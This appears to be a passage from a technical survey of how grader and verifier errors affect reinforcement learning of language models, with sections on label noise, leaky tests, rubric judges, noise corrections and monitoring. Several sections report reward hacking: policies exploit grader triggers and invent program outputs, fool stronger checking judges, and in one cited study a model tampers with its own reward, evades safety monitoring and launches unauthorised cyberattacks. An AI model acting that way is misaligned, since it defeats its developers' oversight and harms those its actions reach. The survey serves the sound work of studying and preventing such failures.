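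The formula for the gap suggests why false positives do more harm here than false negatives. If 20% of responses are correct and J is 0.3, the gap is 1.26 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.70 when all are false positives.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They reversed the rewards for all four responses to a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Without reversals, the policy's score on the test set MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions reversed, where J is 0.2, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where J is 0, the policy failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust to reversals. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4.

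A reversal that covers the whole group is a mild kind of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that it turns every advantage A in the group into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

so at 20% noise the average push keeps its direction and 60% of its size. The cap on updates makes the real effect less tidy.

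Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, drawing new noise each time a problem came up, and scored it with the true tests on 90 others. The average reward rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in a run without noise. With whole-group noise of up to 20%, the reward stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% noise and substantially lower at 40%. The small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. The researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data, and they state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

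Noise applied to responses separately did more harm. With 10% noise, reversing all the test results of individual responses lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought noise on individual responses only makes rewards sparser.

One explanation is GRPO's normalisation. If all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. Reversing only one reward gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65. At a noise rate of 10%, at least one of the eight rewards is reversed 57% of the time, so problems the policy already solves reliably become a source of random updates. The comparison uses only two runs for each kind of individual noise, though the study's second model, GLM4-9B, showed a similar pattern.

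The same noise can lower performance much more under harsher training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that used a fixed number of passes, a penalty for diverging from the reference model and no cap on updates. Random errors in those experiments lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Wrong labels and leaky tests

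An error in an answer key recurs every time the policy is trained on that question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied a case in which the key contains the policy's own mistakes. They started with a dataset that Rulin Shao and colleagues had built from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on that dataset had seemed to show that a model could learn from entirely wrong labels.

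Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels by hand and found that 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original checker had missed an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with these lists, and removed 16.4% of the dataset. This left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these incorrect labels gave lower scores than training on clean ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME contest and 8.5 on the AMC contest. The model did about as well as, or slightly worse than, one rewarded for any boxed answer. It still beat the untrained model with a single attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels because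 the incorrect labels matched answers it already tended to give.

The average drop in benchmark scores grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Five modified training algorithms, including corrections designed for noisy rewards, did no better than plain GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

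Test suites for code usually err by accepting incorrect programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. In one condition, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang also used the larger type of test set to score the models from both conditions on new problems.

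The policy trained on the original tests ended 0.20 points behind. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer watching only that number would have overestimated the policy.

Some of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite were correct, since the extra tests have faults of their own. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed real bugs in 47.57%. The policy does not seem to have learned to produce these bugs. Their share did not grow after the first steps, even in runs twice as long, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. The main results held in two other model families, but all the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger policy might still exploit the same tests.

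Systematic false negatives also harm the trained model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule checker's wrong rejections raised the final average from 51.82% to 54.46%. When the cause of a rejection is easy to avoid, the policy often learns to avoid it. One policy began putting every answer in a box because Math-Verify looked for one, and another switched to Chinese when an artificially faulty grader rejected correct answers in English.

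### Errors that the policy can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faults into an otherwise perfect grader and used it to train two small models. The models added and subtracted decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, writing four responses to each of 64 problems at every training step. A perfect grader marked the same responses, so the team could track true accuracy and the faulty grader's error rates throughout.

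| Fault in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls below the clean level |
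| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The last two faults differ only in the word. Under the "Certainly" fault, the policy began its response with that word and then did the arithmetic as before. Under the "python" fault, it wrote a short program and made up its output, giving −33.0534 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with the clean grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

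Suppose 1% of wrong responses contain the word at the start of training. The false positive rate is then 1% and J is 0.99, so the grader looks nearly perfect. A response without the word earns a reward only when its answer is right, whereas a response with the word always earns one, so GRPO makes the word more common. Once every response contains it, the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0. All the rewards in a group are then equal and provide no further training signal. The policy keeps whatever accuracy it had reached if the word accompanies sound working, but if the word accompanies an invented output, the policy has given up the working that produced right answers.

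The damage from a trigger was proportional to its initial frequency multiplied by the average advantage of responses containing it. A word that earned a false reward only half the time did not spread, because solving the problem normally earned about as much reward. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of damage. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on just one side of the true answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which produces more errors, only made accuracy stall.

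These faults were artificial and the task narrow, but ordinary graders can fail in the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based and learned verifiers for mathematics. The rules rejected many correct answers, especially from stronger policies. Learned verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of responses but easier to exploit in training. Gupta and Joshi report that the training reward and the true reward diverged near step 450 with a fine-tuned verifier that writes out its verdict. Simple patterns fooled verifiers of this type up to 77.9% of the time, while those that output only a score stayed robust.

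The study recommends using rules wherever they reliably accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Elsewhere, it recommends backing up the rules with a learned verifier. Its combined verifier added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

Combining a rule checker with a learned verifier can be worse than using the rules alone if the learned verifier is too lenient. Suppose the language-model verifier from the first table rechecks everything the rule checker rejects, and their errors are independent. The false negative rate falls from 10.4% to 1.7%. But nearly every wrong response goes to the second verifier, so the false positive rate rises from 0% to 33.6%, and J drops from 0.90 to 0.65.

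### Good enough or destructive

Plesner and colleagues studied a different kind of noise from Zhu and Kang, so their papers conflict less than the titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy attempted a problem, so the errors partly cancelled over a run. Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that stayed the same throughout training, and they chose labels that matched answers the policy was already likely to give.

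The two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. In one study, making 10% of the labels wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points, and in the other, 30% whole-group noise lowered them by 2.0. At 50% the order reverses, with whole-group noise doing more harm. Lv and colleagues' policy learned nothing when half the questions had reversed rewards, while Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the labels were wrong. A reversed reward reinforces every wrong answer to the question, rather than only the one given by a wrong label.

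A developer with a few per cent of labels wrong can therefore expect a modest loss from either kind of error. The word "destructive" applies to datasets such as BIRD, where most of the sampled labels were wrong. Neither study tested a grader with an exploitable error, and a low initial error rate is little reassurance with such a grader.

Experiments with real judges suggest that graders need to be more accurate than the flipping experiments imply. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of five graders, judges that were at most 81% accurate on a balanced test left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On that test, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of about 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed the policy's improvement. The harm suggests that the weaker judges' errors were systematic, or more common on the policy's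 responses than on the test.

This experiment doesn't establish a general threshold, because it used a single policy and no judge between 81% and 92%. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training with even their weak 4B judge raised the policy's score from 0.487 to 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30B judge. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found that a policy trained with a 75% accurate reward model was nearly as good as one trained with an 85% accurate model, while one trained with a 65% accurate model was clearly worse. The least accurate model also gave scores closer together, so accuracy may not have been the only cause of the difference.

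### Why random rewards helped some Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, which have a J of 0 and should give a model nothing to learn from, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

One proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards is GRPO's cap on changes to a token's probability. Without the cap, random rewards would push the probability up and down equally on average. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, often 20%, the cap blocks further change in that direction but still allows change in the other. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, so the cap blocks only decreases, and the token becomes even more likely. The update therefore strengthens whatever the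 model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well for it on mathematics.

Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group of researchers argues that the cap's effect is too small to matter and that strong models in general can gain from random rewards. The studies used different prompts, caps and models, so the question remains open.

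Part of the gain probably has nothing to do with mathematics. Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and gave a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases such as "we know that". Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500, nearly as high as with correct rewards. Its score then declined because it kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. A base model that scores 5% may already be able to solve most of the problems, and may only need to learn to work through them and finish with an answer in the expected form.

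Random labels differ from random rewards. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answers had been replaced with random whole numbers, and its accuracy ended 6.7–27.8% lower than before training. Correct answers almost never matched the random numbers, so most of the few rewards given would have gone to wrong answers.

Results from Qwen2.5 models on older mathematics tests are therefore weak evidence that a grader works. A developer can check the grader by training the same policy with random rewards, or with a reward for format alone, and testing all versions on problems published after the model's release.

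### The limit on best-of-N

In best-of-N sampling the grader's errors do not change the policy, but they limit what more samples can achieve. A verifier that outputs a score can use any cut-off. Its ROC curve plots, for every cut-off, the share of correct responses it accepts against the share of wrong ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that accuracy on a given question depends only on this curve and on π, the policy's own accuracy on that question. As N grows, accuracy approaches

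limit = sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

Here s is the slope of the curve at its strictest end, which is the probability that a correct response gets a top score divided by the probability that a wrong one does. If π is 25%, a slope of 3 gives a limit of 50% and a slope of 27 gives 90%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some cut-off accepts correct responses and no wrong ones.

With few samples, other parts of the curve matter more, so accuracy at small N can't predict the limit as N grows. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set of such questions, 4B and 32B verifiers performed alike at first, but a gap opened as samples were added. Accuracy on a question can fall as N grows only if the curve bends the wrong way somewhere, for example because a few wrong responses outscore nearly all the correct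 ones. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples fits this.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses verifiers that only accept or reject. The system returns one of the accepted responses at random, and fails if there are none. Its success rate is the share of accepted responses that are correct, multiplied by the chance of accepting at least one. For two of the graders in the first table and a policy that is right 25% of the time, this gives:

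| Samples | Language-model verifier | Reward model | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 27.9% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 41.6% | 47.2% | 68.4% |
| 8 | 45.1% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| 32 | 45.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |

The more lenient verifier performs better with two samples but is already close to its limit with eight. The reward model rejects 39.2% of correct responses, but this matters little when the policy can generate another response.

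Dorner and colleagues suggest that a similar limit may apply to reinforcement learning. They prove that as the penalty for diverging from the reference model shrinks to zero, the best policy behaves like the reference model with its rejected responses removed. Wrong responses that the verifier accepts therefore keep their original proportion to accepted correct ones. Rad and colleagues' model, by contrast, predicts perfect accuracy whenever J is positive. It treats the verifier's errors as random, so a wrong response that passes once will fail another time and earns less on average than a correct one. Dorner and colleagues assume a verifier that always gives the same response the same score. A wrong response that passes then earns exactly as much as a correct one, so training on that reward does not remove it.

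### What the policy learns beyond the task

A policy that often gains reward by exploiting its grader may learn a more general strategy of representing the grader and doing what it predicts the grader will reward. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking. Such a model can look well behaved as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether models follow what they believe their grader favors or what they believe users and developers want. A model that starts writing Python loops a certain way after learning that its grader favors it may be serving the grader, or it may assume that the user has the same preference. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents stating that the grader favors one thing and that users or developers want another, then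 observed which the models followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it comes from one run. The study did not vary grader quality, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the graders' flaws.

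Anthropic's research bears more directly on flawed graders. In 2025, the company showed that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in its training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

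The model's misbehaviour seemed limited to pursuing reward within the current task, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or plans for reward beyond the task. They had also deliberately chosen hackable environments, so the experiment does not show what a few faulty graders among many sound ones would do. False positives do not always teach a model to cheat. The wrong programs that passed Zhang's leaky tests looked like honest attempts, and their share of the responses did not grow with training.

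## How graders weaken during training, and what restores them

A grader's error rates are averages over the responses in its test sample, but training changes the responses the policy writes. Those rates can therefore get much worse even if the grader stays the same.

Suppose a judge accepts 2% of the wrong solutions that contain an arithmetic slip and 60% of those that leave out a necessary case. Before training, 95% of the policy's wrong solutions contain slips and 5% leave out a case, so the false positive rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. Because the judge catches nearly all the slips, the policy learns to avoid them. Once 80% of the remaining wrong solutions leave out a case, the same judge has a false positive rate of about 48%. The rate rises because the policy has stopped making the mistakes that the judge could detect, even though it has not exploited the judge.

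### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested language models as verifiers, without answer keys, on responses from 15 other models. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers a verifier detected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers grew stronger. The trend also appeared with two other verification prompts and in a test with a 235-billion-parameter model.

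A verifier that detects 17% of wrong answers has a false positive rate of 83%, so its J is at most 0.17. If the policy is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer, it accepts 96.6% of all responses. All eight responses in a GRPO group then pass about 76% of the time, compared with 17% for a perfect verifier, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

These measurements compare different models, none of which had learned from the verifier's rewards, so they can't show how fast a grader weakens during a training run. The fixed process reward model that Cui and colleagues tested lost accuracy during training, but few studies have tracked a grader's errors throughout training.

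### A judge's mistakes and a rubric's omissions

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) studies how rubric judges weaken during training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the responses, but its grades were not used as rewards.

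Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit on 300 test prompts. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
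| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures cover only new credits, so they don't mean that 65% of the final medical reward was false. Some increase might also occur without exploitation, because a policy that already meets the easy criteria gains more of its new credits from borderline cases. But the HealthBench scores support the conclusion that the policy got worse. Under the weak medical judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while under the strong judge it ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits under the weak judge.

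The two judges had scored fairly similarly beforehand. Measured against medical experts' labels on older models' responses, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3% and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2%, about the same as the panel members. A developer could easily have chosen the cheaper judge based on those scores.

A language model sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose when the criterion asked for a dose and a maximum. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the causes occurred in almost the same proportions for both. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for absent content "vacuous credit" and reports that explicit checks for the required information, combined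 with rubrics that adapt during training, improved on fixed rubrics in medical tasks.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the policy from the strong-judge medical run to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

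The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, while only 8.6% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. A policy can satisfy the first kind of criterion by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the weights, and they trained each configuration only once. They also told the judges in the rubric-free comparison to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which may have favoured the untrained model.

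*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the same explanation. A trained medical policy improved on criteria about coverage but got worse on criteria from physicians, even though the same judge scored the same responses on both. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both physician criteria.

A developer can use two comparisons to separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. Regrading responses with the same rubric and a stronger judge reveals the mistakes. Having people or strong judges compare responses without the rubric reveals the gaps. An outside benchmark may miss those gaps if it was written the same way. HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion (76.1% of its weight), and its scores improved steadily in the same run whose answers judges disfavored when comparing them without the rubric.

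### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward of 0 or 1 with

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

AceMath-7B-RM has a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, so an accepted response gets a reward of 1.67 and a rejected one gets −0.03. The model accepts 60.8% of correct responses, so a correct response earns 0.608 × 1.67 − 0.392 × 0.03, or 1 on average. A wrong response earns 0 on average.

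Ordinary GRPO would undo this correction, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. The researchers therefore either used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or divided by an estimate of what it would be with a perfect grader.

The error rates were estimated on about 1,500 problems, 20% of the training data, set aside for that purpose. On GSM8K, the variant of the correction without division raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with two real reward models. On code, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The policies had only 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.

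In that variant, using one pair of error rates for every problem just multiplies all the advantages by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so lowering the penalty might give some of the same gain.

Gupta and Joshi describe a second approach, by Cai and colleagues, that needs only the false negative rate. It reweights accepted and rejected responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader. During training, a small verifier rechecks about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to keep the estimate of the false negative rate current. When the researchers made the checker reject certain answer formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, their corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

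Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) casts some doubt on this, since it found that errors on the same problem were correlated. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the correction based on false negatives failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Nobody has tested either method against an exploitable error, and rates estimated before training would be out of date by the time the policy had learned to exploit it.

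### Rechecking only the rejections

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a second verifier can concentrate on the answers they reject. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a widely used rule checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. Early in a training run, the checker found no correct response for 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language models. The policy could have learned from the hard problems that make up the difference.

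TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples, reads a response only after the rule checker rejects it. It added about 6% to the training cost. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Nearly all of the first model's gain came from one test, which the team built from hard-to-verify answers. The model's score rose by 10 points on that test and changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 on the other three. The training problems were also ones where the rule checker was known to reject correct answers, so training on an ordinary problem set would probably help less.

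TinyV can't remove a false positive and may add new ones, but Xu and colleagues do not report its own false positive rate.

### Retraining the grader or calling in a trusted one

When a grader accepts something it shouldn't, a developer with access to its weights can add labeled examples of the mistake to its training data and retrain it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining a judge this way reduced the average number of false positives per run by more than 90% and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges, so a developer would have to keep searching as the policy changes.

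Another option is to let a trusted grader supply the rewards on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted faults. With a trusted grader on every tenth step, policies that would otherwise have stalled kept improving, though slowly. Preventing a collapse required a trusted grader on every second step, and the policy still produced the trigger.

A simple calculation suggests why the collapse needed so much more trusted grading. Suppose a response with the trigger is always wrong, while an honest response is right with probability p. If the trusted grader marks a share f of the steps, the average reward is 1 − f for a response with the trigger and p for an honest one. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, honest responses get more reward only when p exceeds 1 − f. That threshold is 90% when f is 10%, and 50% when f is 50%.

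Applying this remedy to a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million responses, would require about 530,000 trusted verdicts at every tenth step, or 2.65 million at every second step. People could not supply that many, so the trusted grader would have to be a slower program or a larger model.

### Buying labels for selected problems

Labels for individual problems can be much cheaper than a trusted grader, because one correct answer can be used to check every response to a problem. Without labels, a developer can treat the policy's majority answer as correct, but training then reinforces the policy's mistakes. In one such run cited by Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

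*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages in the group. In the primes example, three of the eight responses gave 78 and two gave the correct answer, 77. Majority voting gives the three responses an advantage of +1.29 and the two correct ones −0.77. Using the true answer changes these to −0.58 and +1.73. The distance between the two lists of advantages is 4.8, out of a possible 5.7. If no response had been correct, the true advantages would all be zero and the distance would be only 2.8. By this measure, a label is most valuable when the policy has produced the right answer but a wrong answer wins the vote.

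This distance can't be calculated before the label is bought, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier uses the policy's hidden states, the spread of its answers and their lengths to estimate whether the majority answer is right. CARE trains the policy on the majority answers it rates most reliable, and multiplies the advantages from each by its estimated probability of being right. A second classifier ranks the other problems by predicted distance, and the developer buys labels for the top ones, up to 20% of all problems. CARE discards the rest.

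| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. CARE beat even selection by true distance, which kept every remaining majority answer, right or wrong. Much of CARE's gain therefore comes from discarding doubtful problems. Wang and colleagues found that the other selection methods also improved without their unlabelled problems.

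The experiment covers wrong majority answers in mathematics, and a smaller one covers logic puzzles. A developer might use the same idea to decide which verdicts from a purchased grader to check, but would need to retrain the classifiers for that grader's errors.

### Learning only from detected failures

Sometimes success is impractical to confirm but failures are easy to catch. For example, a program that fails one public test is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests, 20.7% were wrong on one set of coding problems and 64.5% on another.

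The NOPO method lowers the probability of rejected responses and never directly reinforces accepted ones. The push against a rejected response fades as its probability falls below the reference model's, so the policy does not keep moving away from the same failure. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of responses in the group that were accepted. If two of eight are accepted, the weight is 0.25. If none are, the weight is zero, because the group contains no better response to move towards.

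NOPO needs no extra labels or estimates of error rates. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a competitive programming problem from CodeContests in at least one of several attempts.

| Attempts | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | NOPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

With a single attempt, NOPO barely improves on the untrained model and falls far behind GRPO. It has an advantage only when the policy can make many attempts, and giving a user one correct answer then requires a grader that can pick it out from the rest. The method also depends on catching most failures. On olympiad mathematics, a language model checking answers from models in its own family caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, and GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger of the two policies.

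The errors in these experiments came from incomplete checks, without any planted trigger. NOPO never penalizes a wrong response that passes the checks, so such a response can still gain probability as the rejected ones lose it.

### What to monitor during a run

The training reward cannot show that a grader is failing, because both real improvement and exploitation raise it. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, but in the runs with weak judges, the panel's score peaked about halfway through. A developer should therefore score the same responses with a trusted grader and plot that score beside the training reward.

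*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a procedure for monitoring the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's responses to prompts unlike the training prompts. The developer tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. A widening gap is the warning sign, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

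How often to check a grader depends on how fast a policy can find its flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A check every 20 or 25 steps would give two or three readings before the earliest exploitation, at step 68.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. The signal followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But it measures progress towards the rubric, so it would not detect a bad rubric.

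The trusted grader can be wrong too. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check them. People should therefore read some responses at each checkpoint, preferably a random sample of those the training grader accepted. If they read 100 per checkpoint, a rise in the share that are wrong from 5% to 15% would usually be distinguishable from chance, but a rise from 5% to 10% would not.

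Average accuracy can also hide damage that is visible in results for individual problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, across three models trained on their own majority answers, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while average single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose. Plotting accuracy over many attempts beside single-attempt accuracy would help developers notice such losses.

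## Using a reward model or judge that someone else trained

A lab can test an outside grader on labelled responses from the lab's own policy, just as it would test a grader it built. But the grader's developer chose the base model, training data and output format with other users in mind, and may later change or withdraw the grader. So a grader with excellent test scores can still be a poor training reward.

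### Fit with the policy

Malik and colleagues checked whether the reward models that score highest on RewardBench 2 also train the best policies. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine benchmarks. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1. They also had each reward model choose among 16 of the policy's responses to each question. The table shows four of the 17 reward models. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are collections of preference pairs.

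| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |

Benchmark scores were good predictors of how well reward models chose among finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. For training, a reward model's origin mattered more than its benchmark score. The reward model with the highest score improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had learned from preference data with prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the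 policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

The mismatch would seem small to someone choosing a reward model, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues do not establish why it matters so much. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model did not close the gap. They trained only one policy, so the experiment does not show whether the Llama-based reward model would work well for a Llama-based policy. They advise laboratories to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. This costs more and removes much of the convenience of using a reward model that someone else trained.

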